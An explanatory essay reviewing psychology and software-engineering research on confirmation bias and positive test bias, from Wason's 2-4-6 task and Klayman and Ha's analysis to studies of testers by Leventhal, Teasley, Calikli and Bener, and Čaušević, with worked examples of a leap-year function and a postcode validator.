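# Confirmation bias and positive test bias in checking code believed correct

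## How a search for confirming cases can miss an error

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, or give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. People who check software show a version of it that researchers call positive test bias. They run many more tests on inputs where they expect the program to succeed than on inputs that might make it fail. The idea goes back to a 1960 psychology experiment on number sequences, and psychologists have argued ever since about how much of the behaviour is a mistake.

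In software, the belief being checked is usually that a program meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. A test runs the program on some input and compares the output with what the specification requires. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right. Usually it is an assertion, a line of code that fails the test if the program returns anything other than the expected output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that testers in industry mostly work without a formal specification, so a person has to judge the outputs from informal expectations and knowledge of the field. Their survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases.

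In code review, someone other than the author reads a change and decides whether to accept it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes from one branch of the code into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main branch as the first reason to use one. Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems such as Codex, Cursor and Claude Code that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues, based on a study of more than 120,000 code repositories, that adoption of these agents was between 22% and 29% in February 2026.

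*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, which used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Other things also changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't show that agents caused the whole rise. Still, many people now have to check code they did not write and may have some reason to think correct, and they have time to try only a few inputs.

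### Wason's number rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that this triple conformed to a simple rule relating the three numbers. To find the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and after each one the experimenter told them whether it conformed. They kept a written record, so they did not have to remember earlier triples and results. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they continued until they found the correct rule, gave up or had spent 45 minutes.

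The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". The opening triple suggests something narrower, and the most common first guess was that the numbers go up by 2. A 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four conformed, and she announced that each number is the previous one plus two. Any triple that goes up by 2 is also in increasing order, so more tests of this kind could not have revealed her mistake. Testing 2, 4, 7 would have revealed it, because her guess excludes that triple and the rule allows it. She announced three more wrong rules, all variations on equal spacing, before she reached the right one after 17 minutes.

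Six of the 29 students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced nothing. The six tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong tried 3.68. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that clashed with each student's written reasons to triples that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 tried no clashing triples.

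The records of the successful students show that the alternative takes little cleverness. One student began with even numbers going up in twos. She then dropped the step of two (2, 6, 10), then the equal steps (2, 6, 8), and later the even numbers (1, 17, 23), keeping some earlier features each time. She had the rule nine minutes after starting. Wason observes that anyone can change a triple that worked so that it no longer fits the guess, and see if it still works, without having a rival theory.

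In the paper's task, a "no" answer does not by itself count against a guess. The triple 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", but the guess "increasing by 2" also predicts a "no", so the answer doesn't rule it out. When a guess is too narrow, only a triple that the guess excludes and the true rule admits can eliminate it. A student could therefore get many "no" answers and be no nearer to the true rule, which matters to anyone counting tests.

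Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously try to refute their own ideas outside an obviously scientific setting. He considered some excuses for them. Students who knew number-series puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. Of the thirteen who announced a single wrong rule, ten got it right at their next announcement and three announced nothing further, which suggests that one correction was enough to make the ten consider other rules. The nine who made more than one wrong announcement are harder to excuse. More than half of the triples written straight after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that the experimenter had just rejected, and three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently thinking it was new. Wason adds that outside the laboratory there is no experimenter to tell people that an inference is wrong.

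Wetherick (1962), as recounted in Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), objected that a triple in the experiment does not show the intention behind it. Someone who writes 3, 5, 7 may hope to confirm "numbers going up by 2" or to rule out "ascending even numbers", and in the second case a "yes" is the refutation they wanted. The reasons that Wason had participants write down partly answer this objection. Testers often leave only a list of test inputs, which does not show what they intended.

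### When a positive test is the better choice

Klayman and Ha (1987) gave a more damaging reply in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argue that "seeking disconfirmation" had been used to mean both examining cases one expects to lack the property of interest and examining the cases most likely to prove one wrong. These coincide in the 2-4-6 task because Wason designed it that way, but in general they need not.

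On this account, Wason's students followed a positive test strategy, testing their guess on cases where they expected the property to be present. If H is the set of cases that fit the guess and T is the set that has the property, a positive test picks a case from H and refutes the guess if the case lies outside T. Its chance of refuting the guess is therefore P(not T given H), the share of H that lies outside T. A negative test picks a case from outside H and refutes the guess if the case lies in T, so its chance is P(T given not H). These chances depend on how H and T overlap, as the table shows for someone who believes the rule is "increasing by 2".

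| Position of the guess | True rule in the example | Chance that a positive test refutes | Chance that a negative test refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the true set | Increasing numbers | Zero | Above zero (2, 4, 7 does it) |
| Overlapping the true set | Three even numbers | Above zero (1, 3, 5 does it) | Above zero (4, 6, 2 does it) |
| Surrounding the true set | Consecutive even numbers | Above zero (1, 3, 5 does it) | Zero |
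| Identical with the true set | Increasing by 2 | Zero | Zero |

Klayman and Ha also consider a guess that shares no case with the truth, so that every positive test refutes it. This cannot happen in Wason's task, because the triple 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the true rule. The row for the surrounding guess shows a problem with the usual advice. A person who tried only triples outside the guess would never find the error, while the supposedly biased person, who tries triples inside it, would.

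Nobody knows in advance which row applies. But the two chances are tied together, and a tester may have a rough idea of the quantities that tie them:

P(not T given H) = 1 − P(T)/P(H) + P(T given not H) × P(not H)/P(H)

Here P(T) is the share of all cases that have the property, and P(H) is the share that the guess covers. If the guess is about the right size, P(H) is about equal to P(T), the first two terms nearly cancel, and the chance that a positive test refutes the guess is about P(not T)/P(T) times the chance that a negative test does. This multiplier is large when the property is rare. Suppose that 10% of cases have the property, the guess also covers 10%, and half of the cases it covers lack the property. A positive test then refutes the guess half the time. The cases that the guess missed are 5% of the total and are among the 90% it doesn't cover, so a negative test finds one about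 5.6% of the time.

Positive tests are the better choice when the property is present in fewer than half of all cases and the guess is about as broad as the truth, or somewhat broader without covering more than half of the cases. When the property is present in more than half of all cases, negative tests are better if the guess is about as broad as the truth, or somewhat narrower but still covers at least half of the cases. Otherwise, the better choice depends on which cases the guess and the truth cover. Klayman and Ha think that most real questions concern rare things, such as diseases, and that people seldom hold a guess they know to be far too broad or too narrow. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) reached a similar result for learners who have no list of possible rules. They found that positive testing is close to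 optimal as long as each hypothesis covers less than half of the possible cases.

This defence does not cover Wason's task. Increasing triples make up only about a sixth of all triples, so the property is rare enough, but "increasing by 2" covers a far smaller share, and every triple that fits it also fits the true rule. A student who wrote down random triples that broke the guess would have had about a one in six chance each time of hearing "yes", which would have shown that the guess was wrong.

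It also matters which of the two errors is worse. A personnel director who dreads hiring somebody incompetent should examine the applicants judged competent, which is a positive test. This suits the director even when it leaves some good applicants undiscovered. With a serious contagious disease, missing a case is the worse error, so the people to re-examine are those the test cleared.

People can also drop positive testing when the situation suggests a different test. In another of Wason's tasks, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the participant has to pick the cards that could refute the rule that every vowel is backed by an even number. Only E and 7 could, but most people pick E and 4, or E alone. When Griggs and Cox changed the rule to say that anyone drinking beer in a pub must be over 19, people were much more likely to make the correct choice, which is to check the beer drinkers and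 the under-19s. Klayman and Ha take positive testing to be a default that people use when such clues are missing or the mental load is high. They mention that replacing "yes" and "no" with DAX and MED in the 2-4-6 task greatly improved success. Software researchers have since used Wason's tasks to score developers.

McKenzie's review chapter, *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, reserves the term confirmation bias for testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically leads to too much confidence. By that definition, a lopsided choice of tests is inefficient but not necessarily biased. A student who tries four triples that go up by 2 and concludes only that such triples fit the rule makes no error until they announce that the rule is "increasing by 2". McKenzie also describes how testing and evaluation can combine to produce bias. People give more weight to a feature's presence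 than to its absence, and in a positive test presence confirms the hypothesis, so favourable results count for more than they should.

Researchers still use these terms loosely. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-discovery games for language models, uses "confirmation bias" to mean the proportion of positive tests in a game. That is defensible there because positive tests rarely refute the player's guess in these games, but the same proportion would mean little in a game where the guess was broader than the true rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which also tests language models on Wason's task, acknowledges the objection that positive testing is not necessarily confirmation bias.

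### A leap-year function and a postcode check

Programs that sort inputs into two classes fit this scheme. One example is a function that receives a year and returns "true" for a leap year. According to the US Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year in the current civil calendar is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The year 2000 was therefore a leap year, but 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not. A programmer who remembers just the first half of the rule writes a function that checks only for divisibility by 4.

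That function marks 100 years in every 400 as leap years, but the calendar has only 97. The set of years that the function marks, H, surrounds the set of real leap years, T. Testing a random year divisible by 4 exposes the bug 3 times in 100, which matches the formula above (1 − 97/100, with nothing to add, because no leap year lies outside H). Testing any other year never exposes it. A tester who took Wason's lesson to be "try the cases that you expect to come out negative" could test 2023, 2025, 2026, 2027 and so on indefinitely, and every test would pass.

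A random year divisible by 4 exposes the bug 3 times in 100, so testing 23 such years gives a slightly better than even chance of finding it. But people rarely pick years at random. They pick years they know, and the function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, the century year that comes most easily to mind. A tester who reads the specification and checks its exception will try century years, and a random century year exposes the bug 3 times in 4. These are also positive tests, because every century year is divisible by 4. The chance that a positive test finds the bug therefore ranges from zero to three quarters, depending on how the tester chooses the year.

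Excel has a similar bug. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel copied this error from Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, to stay compatible with it. Microsoft has knowingly left the error in place because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. The only remaining symptom is that the day-of-the-week function gives wrong results for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people use. Excel treats 2100 correctly, so even a tester who thought to check a century year could miss the error by trying 2100 instead of 1900.

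A postcode check can fail in the opposite direction. Ordnance Survey's *Product details*, from Britain's mapping agency, lists six valid formats for a British postcode, including those of M2 5BQ, DN16 9AA and EC1A 1HQ. Suppose a validator, a function meant to accept well-formed postcodes and reject everything else, handles five of the formats correctly but rejects that of EC1A 1HQ. Everything it accepts is well formed, so H lies inside T, as in Wason's task, and no test of an input it accepts can expose the bug.

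Testing random strings that the validator rejects is also of little use. Some rejected strings are valid, so P(T given not H) is above zero, but nearly all random strings of letters and digits are malformed, and the validator is right to reject them. A tester can find the bug with six tests by taking one example of each format in the specification and checking whether the validator accepts it. Klayman and Ha call this a positive target test, which checks whether the guess covers a case known to have the property. A tester who tried only one of the six formats, chosen at random, would find the bug one time in six.

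The same approach fails on the leap-year function. Leap years such as 2016, 2020 and 2024 are all divisible by 4, so a tester who starts from known leap years will see every test pass. Testing known ordinary years is slightly more likely to reveal the bug, since 3 of the 303 in every 400 years expose it.

A test classed as "positive" can therefore be the one that finds the bug. EC1A 1HQ is valid input, so a researcher who sorts tests by the validity of their input will count a test of it as positive, even though the validator rejects it. A tester can cover valid inputs thoroughly without running any invalid ones, and many invalid inputs may all test the same easy rejection, so the numbers of positive and negative tests in a suite do not measure how likely it was to find what was wrong.

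A tester also differs from Wason's students in that, given a correct oracle, any test can refute the belief that the program is correct. The students' guess divided triples into those that fit and those that don't, and some of their tests could not have refuted it. The belief "this program is correct" covers every input. It implies that the function will return "true" for 2024 and "false" for 2023 and 1900, and that the validator will accept EC1A 1HQ and reject a random word. A result of "false" for 2024 would have refuted the belief as conclusively as a wrong answer for 1900. A tester who tries only ordinary inputs can therefore still find some errors, and will catch a program that is badly broken.

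The bias must come from how the tester chooses inputs and interprets results. A tester who thinks of leap years as "every fourth year" will choose test years with that rule in mind and overlook the years on which the function fails. Ten passes for years between 2004 and 2040 then seem to show that the function works for all years, although that period contains no difficult cases.

The condition about the oracle is also easy to violate. If the tester half-remembers the leap-year rule in the same way as the programmer, even testing 1900 won't reveal the error, because the tester writes down "leap year" as the expected answer, the function returns "true", and the test passes.

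## The first experiments with software testers, 1993 to 1994

In the early 1990s Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and their colleagues studied how people choose inputs when they test a program. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reported two experiments on functional testing, in which the tester works from the specification without looking at the code. Participants of varying expertise mostly tested the behavior described in the specification. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman also compared programs with and without errors, and recorded testers as they talked through their work.

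Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues had already reviewed their earlier findings in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (1993). They reported that for every test that challenged the program, testers ran about four designed to show that it worked.

### Sorting the tests

Leventhal and colleagues used equivalence classes to sort tests into positive and negative. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a program should treat alike, so a tester can try one to represent the rest. For a program that records exam marks as whole numbers from 0 to 100, those numbers form a valid class. Numbers below 0, numbers above 100 and entries that are not numbers form three invalid classes. A test of 57 is then positive and a test of 140 is negative.

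The researchers also used boundary conditions, the values at the edge of a class, where programmers can easily write "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". In the exam program, 0 and 100 are positive tests at the boundary, and −1 and 101 are negative ones.

As with the postcode validator, a positive test can expose a bug, for instance if the exam program wrongly rejects 100.

The specifications came in three levels of completeness. The right-hand column shows how each might read for the exam program.

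| Level | What it describes | Exam program |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A sketch of the features | "Records exam marks" |
| Positive only | What the program does with valid input | "Stores any whole number from 0 to 100" |
| Positive and negative | What the program does with valid and invalid input | "Stores any whole number from 0 to 100 and shows an error message for anything else" |

Expertise varied as well. The 1993 review has "professionals" in its title, but the advanced testers in the 1994 experiments were final-year undergraduates and graduate students in computer science. The results on expertise therefore mostly concern years of study and don't show the effect of long experience in a testing department.

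### Four positive tests to one

Leventhal and colleagues found strong positive test bias in every condition, though it was weaker among more expert testers and with more complete specifications. The evidence is more consistent for expertise than for specifications, because only one of the two experiments by Teasley and colleagues supported an effect of completeness. The abstracts of the three papers give no group means or numbers of participants, so "partially mitigated" could mean a large reduction or a small one.

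A ratio of four positive tests to one negative is more lopsided for some programs than for others. Someone who tests the exam program with 12, 35, 57, 80 and 140 has run four positive tests and one negative test. Three of the five repeat a class already covered, and two of the invalid classes go untested. But if a payroll program has 40 valid classes and 10 invalid ones, a tester who covers every class with one input each also runs four positive tests for every negative one.

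The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish a preference for positive tests from even coverage of a program that has mostly valid classes. To show a preference, a researcher has to compare the tests people ran with the tests they could have run. The effects of expertise are less exposed to this problem. If beginners and advanced students test the same program from the same specification, they face the same set of classes, so the program can't explain a difference between them.

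### Where the testers got their hypotheses

A list of inputs also leaves out the tester's reasons for choosing them, which was Wetherick's complaint about Wason's number triples. Those reasons matter for the 1994 work because Teasley and colleagues define a positive test strategy as testing with cases meant to support the hypothesis, whereas Klayman and Ha define it by what the tester expects.

In the second study in their paper, Leventhal and colleagues looked more closely at the reasons for the bias. Testers talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers examined the hypotheses behind their tests. What the testers said supported the idea that the specification drives these hypotheses. Roughly, a tester reads that the program does something and then checks that it does. The researchers again judged the testing to be biased.

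Leventhal and colleagues reported in 1993 that skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, tested the program against it and still showed positive test bias. Someone like this, given the exam program without a specification, would presumably decide that marks run from 0 to 100 and enter a few marks in that range. So the neglect of invalid input can't be due entirely to specifications that fail to mention it.

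An invented specification may also be wrong. If bonus points can raise marks to 110, a tester who assumes a limit of 100 will report a bug if the program correctly accepts 105, and will miss the bug if it rejects 105.

Written specifications carry the same risk. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich in which 41 students derived test cases from flawed specifications. All of them missed one incorrect statement, and none wrote a correct test for it. Eighty percent recognised another incorrect statement, but only 47% explicitly corrected it. Apparently about a third of the students noticed the error but followed the specification anyway.

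That result fits the think-aloud study and makes its findings more worrying. The students took both their test inputs and the expected outputs from the specification, so a program that repeated a mistake in the specification would have passed their tests, as with the half-remembered leap-year rule.

The Munich experiment also gives some support to fuller specifications, which may have to say what a program must not do in order to cover invalid input. With one exception, the students derived correct tests from negatively worded requirements at least as often as from the others, though one might expect such wording to confuse testers. Leventhal and colleagues themselves concluded that complete and thorough specifications are important for effective testing.

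### Whether errors in the program make a difference

In 1993 Leventhal and colleagues wrote that "the presence/absence of program errors may reduce positive test bias", without making clear which of the two reduces it. In 1994 they reported that the presence of errors increased the bias in some cases. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the first means that the absence of errors reduces the bias. The effect remained inconclusive, which the researchers linked to the types of software they had used.

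Finding an error could plausibly lead a tester toward either negative or positive tests. Teasley and colleagues suggested that a tester who finds an error may start looking for more of the same kind, and that this leads to negative testing. But an error on ordinary input can also lead the tester to try more ordinary input. If the exam program stores 57 as 75, for example, the obvious next step is to try 58, 12 and 90, which are all sensible positive tests.

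*How do students test software units?* (2021) found that some students wrote tests only for bugs they had already spotted, which hints at this narrowing. However, those students had read the code, which functional testers do not do. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to vary where the errors lie as well as whether there are any. An error that shows up on a mark of 57 and one that shows up only on a mark of 140 could easily have opposite effects on what the tester tries next.

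### A bias, or the job the testers had

Functional testing means checking a program against its specification, and the participants did that, so calling them biased seems a little harsh.

They also had a practical reason to stay close to the document. When a specification doesn't cover a case, the tester often has no oracle, meaning no way to judge whether the program's output is correct. For example, if the specification is minimal and a tester enters a mark of 140, the exam program might reject the entry, store it or reduce it to 100. Before calling any of these a failure, the tester has to decide what the program should do, which may be someone else's decision to make.

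This defence of the testers can also explain some of the improvement with fuller specifications. The most complete kind covers the mark of 140, so a tester who works through the document line by line will test that mark, and the researchers will count a negative test. But this tester is still just following the document and is no more eager to find failures than before. Later researchers therefore classed tests by whether the specification states the behaviour, so a test of an error message it describes counts as following the specification.

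The defence that people were only working down the document explains the remaining bias less well. If it were right, those with the fullest specifications should have covered invalid input about as well as valid input. Leventhal and colleagues found positive test bias in that group too, although measuring how much was missing requires counting the classes in each program. The defence also doesn't apply to the computer scientists who invented their own specifications, because they had no document to follow.

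Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, argue that testing at every level should aim to make the code fail, and they cite earlier work by Teasley and Leventhal as evidence that testers do otherwise. By that standard, following the specification is not enough. But trying to make code fail doesn't require invalid input. A tester who wanted to break the leap-year function would try 1900, a valid input that Leventhal's team would have to count as a positive test.

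Many beginners seem to think that testing is meant to show that software works. *How do students test software units?* places its students mainly at this stage, the first phase in a classification by Beizer, though some had moved on to thinking that testing is meant to show that software does not work. Almost all of their test sets were far from complete, and most covered only the happy path, the ordinary course of a program on expected input. Some students tested only the examples in the exercise. The belief that testing is meant to show that software works would be enough to explain the choice of ordinary inputs, without any further error of reasoning.

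*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research in the field, nevertheless treats confirmation bias as the explanation for testers' preference for confirming tests. The surplus of positive tests is the main evidence for the bias, so using the bias to explain the surplus is circular without independent evidence. A missing oracle could produce the same surplus, as could a belief that the purpose of testing is to show that the program works. The think-aloud study provides the best independent evidence in this early work, but it mainly supports the claim that testers get their ideas from the specification, which is compatible with all three explanations.

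The right remedy depends on the explanation. If testers lack an oracle, they need a better specification or someone to ask. But a longer specification may do little for testers who think the purpose of testing is to show that the code works, because they need a different understanding of the job.

### What the neglected tests can find

Whatever its cause, the surplus of positive tests does harm only if the tests people leave out would have found bugs. Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark measured this in a 2011 experiment, reported in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*. Fourteen master's students at Mälardalen University in Sweden each wrote and tested a program that calculates the score in a bowling game. Some wrote the tests before the code and others after. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on everyone else's program.

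Čaušević and colleagues defined positive and negative tests differently from Leventhal's team. They counted a test as negative if it exercised the program in a way that the requirements do not specify. The students wrote 146 positive tests and 71 negative ones. The positive tests detected errors 226 times and the negative tests 348 times, or about 1.5 detections per positive test and 4.9 per negative test. The researchers also calculated a score that gave a test more credit for failing on a good program than on a poor one, and the negative tests earned 69% of the total.

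These figures count detections, so the same bug can be counted more than once. If ten students forgot to reject a roll that knocks down eleven pins, a single test of eleven pins could add ten to the total. Some detections may also reflect unclear requirements rather than errors. The researchers excluded seven tests whose expected result was wrong, but where the requirements don't specify what the program should do, two students can make different, equally defensible choices. A test based on one choice will fail on a program based on the other. Even if half of the negative tests' detections were disagreements of this kind, each negative test would still have detected about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1.5 for each positive test.

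## Do developers who seek confirmation produce more defects?

The bowling programs were a classroom exercise. Between 2010 and 2015, Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener tried to find out whether the bias does any harm in commercial software, mostly at Turkish companies. They measured the bias by giving working developers Wason's puzzles, rather than by watching them test, and compared the scores with the companies' defect records.

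### Scoring developers with puzzles

The first puzzle was the 2-4-6 task, which the researchers ran much as Wason had. They recorded Wason's ratio of triples that clashed with a person's own hypotheses to triples that fit them, the number of triples that broke the true rule, the number of rules each person announced, and how often someone announced two rules in a row without testing a triple in between. *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013) reports that, as with Wason's students, developers whose first announced rule was right had a higher average ratio (2.43) than the rest (0.75).

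The second puzzle was Wason's selection task, a card problem that Griggs and Cox adapted into a question about drinking beer. In one version, the cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only the D and the 7 can refute the rule, since it allows any letter behind a 3. People who get it wrong usually choose D and 3.

Calikli and Bener compare this to checking that a program initialises (sets up before use) every object of a class called Controller. The programmer should check the Controllers and any uninitialised object of unknown class, since it may be a Controller. Checking objects known to be initialised can't expose a mistake.

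Someone who picks D and 3 may want the rule to be true, or may just be picking the cards it mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. The researchers therefore added versions of the rule containing "not". For "if there is a D, there is not a 3", the right cards are D and 3, so a person who merely matches gets it right. By comparing answers across versions, the researchers sorted people into falsifiers, verifiers and matchers, though many fitted none of these. The written test also had questions with everyday or software content, and developers found the everyday ones much easier than the abstract ones.

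### From five developers to 124 groups

In the first comparison with defects, in 2010, Calikli and colleagues tested 88 people: 34 employees of a large telecommunications company, 26 from three smaller software firms and 28 graduate students. They could match defect records to only five developers, all at the large company. The one who gave up on the 2-4-6 task had the worst record, with defects in 86% of files. The researchers concluded that bias and defects go together, but said they needed more data for a statistically significant result.

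Their figures fit the opposite conclusion about as well. A higher Wason's ratio is supposed to mean less bias, but the two developers with the lowest percentages of defective files (0% and 11%) had the lowest ratios, 0.75 and 0.50. The two with the highest ratios, 1.83 and 1.82, had defects in 38% and 20% of their files.

The results for 12 testers at the same company were also hard to interpret. None of those who reported more bugs than average counted as a falsifier. But testers who reported many bugs also let many through to customers (correlation 0.82), and the researchers suggest that these testers may have had the worst code to check.

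Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, used more of that company's data, from ten releases of a customer-service package. Several developers had usually worked on each file, so the researchers treated each combination of developers as a group, 124 in all. For each group, they averaged the puzzle results and calculated the share of its files with defects. A regression on the puzzle results explained about 42% of the variation in that share.

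In a short companion paper, *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density*, Calikli and Bener (2010) were more cautious. They expected the model to explain only about 33% of the variation in new cases, and they warned that the scores "are not direct indicators of software defect density". They still thought the result was important, because many other things affect defects.

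The 124 groups also make the sample look larger than it was, because they recombine the puzzle results of just 12 or 17 developers (the longer paper gives both numbers). One developer who did badly on the puzzles, wrote poor code and worked on many files would appear in many groups and could produce much of the correlation.

### Predicting which files have defects

The 2013 paper covers five projects, one at a company that makes business-planning (ERP) software and four at the telecommunications company. Calikli and Bener trained a statistical classifier to pick out defective files from nothing but the puzzle results of the people who had worked on them. They trained other classifiers on properties of the code, such as its length and complexity, and on its history of changes. They rated each one by its "balance":

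balance = 1 − √(((1 − d)² + f²) / 2)

Here d is the share of defective files that the classifier catches, and f is the share of sound files that it wrongly flags. A perfect classifier has a balance of 1. The numbers of defective files in the table are approximations calculated from the published defect rates.

| Project | Developers | Files | Defective files | Balance from puzzle results | Balance from code | Balance from changes |
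|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 6 | 3,199 | 224 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Telecom1 | 9 | 826 | 91 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Telecom2 | 4 | 1,481 | 44 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Telecom3 | 7 | 284 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Telecom4 | 17 | 63 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The classifier that used puzzle results did about as well as the other two, which is surprising because it had no information about the code. It caught between 60% and 93% of the defective files but also raised many false alarms. In the ERP project, it caught 91% of the defective files and flagged 31% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would flag about 200 defective files and more than 900 sound ones. The best result, for Telecom4, is based on only about three defective files.

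Adding the puzzle results to the code and change data clearly improved the predictions only in Telecom1, and made them worse in Telecom3. Calikli and Bener acknowledge that the overall improvement was not significant. If the puzzles captured something that the other data missed, adding their results should have improved the predictions.

### What the puzzle results may stand for

The gain was small partly because the puzzle results overlapped with the change data, with correlations as high as 0.94 in Telecom2. That project had only four developers, who can form at most 15 groups, so the puzzle results could do little more than show which group had worked on each of the 1,481 files. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on different files, but the same people had written both sets. The classifier could therefore have learned whose files tended to have defects without learning anything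 about bias. The paper does not compare it with a classifier given only the developers' names, which might have done as well. The researchers also did not test it on developers who were not in the training data.

The way groups were scored may have added to the overlap. The 2013 correlations with defect rates used the score of each group's most biased member. If one developer has a Wason ratio of 0.5 and another has 2.0, any file that both have changed gets 0.5. Files that many people have changed will therefore tend to look like the work of biased developers. Such files may have more defects for other reasons, such as being complicated or changing often.

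The separate correlations are also inconsistent. Wason's ratio, the measure closest to the idea of seeking disconfirmation, had a correlation of −0.25 with the defect rate, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Failures on the abstract card problems had a much stronger correlation (0.54), while scores on the software questions, which most resemble the job, had almost no correlation (0.04). The researchers treat announcing many rules per minute as a sign of poor testing strategy, but the paper lists a correlation of −0.45 for it, meaning that groups with faster guessers tended to have fewer defects. Either the sign is a misprint or the result contradicts their interpretation.

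Calikli and Bener's definition of bias includes an "incompetency to apply strategies to try to fail software code". A developer who wants to break a program but reasons poorly would therefore count as biased. Poor reasoning could also lead a developer to write faulty conditions, in which case the defects would come from the programming and not from lopsided tests. Calikli and Bener recognise that puzzle scores may be related to intelligence and leave the question to future work.

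Nobody recorded the tests these developers ran. The researchers inferred how developers had tested from the defect rate, so the study can't show that biased testing was the link between puzzle scores and defects. They say they would need to study developers individually and observe them testing their own code.

### Who scored as less biased

Calikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, combined 17 measures from the two puzzles into a single score. They scaled the measures, calculated how far a person's results were from the ideal ones, and divided by the greatest possible distance:

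score = √Σ(result − ideal)² / √Σ(worst − ideal)²

A person's score ranges from 0 (ideal results on every measure) to 1 (the worst result on every measure). The sample was 156 software engineers from seven companies, one of them Canadian, and 18 doctoral candidates in computer engineering who had worked in industry for at least two years.

Job title was the only factor that made a significant difference. The doctoral candidates, whom the paper calls researchers, had lower bias scores than everyone else, which accounted for about 8% of the variation. Years of experience in development or testing, company size, undergraduate subject, having a master's degree, and development method made no significant difference. Testers did not differ significantly from developers and analysts, which is odd if the score measures willingness to look for failures, since that is a tester's job.

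Calikli and colleagues' study of 88 people had also found no significant correlation between years of work and performance on the 2-4-6 task, either among the 50 with development experience or among the 27 with testing experience. Employees of the large company had higher Wason ratios than those of the smaller firms, but the two groups did about equally well on the abstract card problems.

Calikli and Bener think the doctoral candidates did better because theory courses and research had trained them in logic and in testing hypotheses. This is plausible, but the 2015 study did not measure training, and people who already reason well may be more likely to start a doctorate. The score also favours people with training in logic, since 11 of its 17 measures come from the card problems.

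In the 2010 results, the graduate students did better than company employees on the abstract cards, but the two groups' Wason ratios did not differ significantly. So training in logic may help people see which card could refute a rule without making them more inclined to try triples that clash with their own guess. That would limit what companies could expect from the logic training that Calikli and Bener recommend.

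The best evidence linking the puzzles to behaviour at work comes from interviews at three of the projects, which Calikli and Bener mention briefly in 2015. The ERP and Telecom2 teams had puzzle results closer to the ideal than the Telecom1 team. Developers and managers said the ERP and Telecom2 teams routinely ran negative tests, while one team ran only positive tests. Calikli and Bener call that team ERP, presumably a slip for Telecom1. If so, the puzzle results agree with what the teams said about their testing. But with only three teams, company rules or a demanding manager could explain the difference just as easily.

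### Professionals' tests at Infosys

The Mälardalen group behind the bowling experiment worked with Infosys, an Indian software company, to study the question more directly by collecting tests that professionals had written. Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues reported the results in *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (2013). In test-driven development (TDD), a developer writes a test that fails, then writes just enough code to pass it, and repeats this for each new piece of behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to use ordinary TDD, use TDD with support for negative testing, or write the tests after the code.

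In their slides for *Industrial Study on Test Driven Development Challenges and Experience*, Čaušević, Shukla and Punnekkat describe a two-week experiment in September 2012, in which employees at ten sites, from Bangalore to Brussels, took part at their own workstations. They mention that some employees suspected the study was evaluating them, which may have affected who volunteered and how hard participants tried.

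Negative tests made up 29% of all tests and 71% of the detections, so the average negative test made about six times as many detections as the average positive test. Both the surplus of positive tests and the difference in detections were statistically significant. As in the classroom experiment, these figures count detections, not distinct bugs.

The 29% includes tests from the group that had support for negative testing, so developers without that support might write a smaller share of negative tests. Test-driven development itself probably affects the share too. In *TDDHQ*, a follow-up paper, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark point out that the method leads people to write positive tests, because each test describes the next thing the program should do. Developers who follow it properly can therefore write a surplus of positive tests without any wish to see the program succeed.

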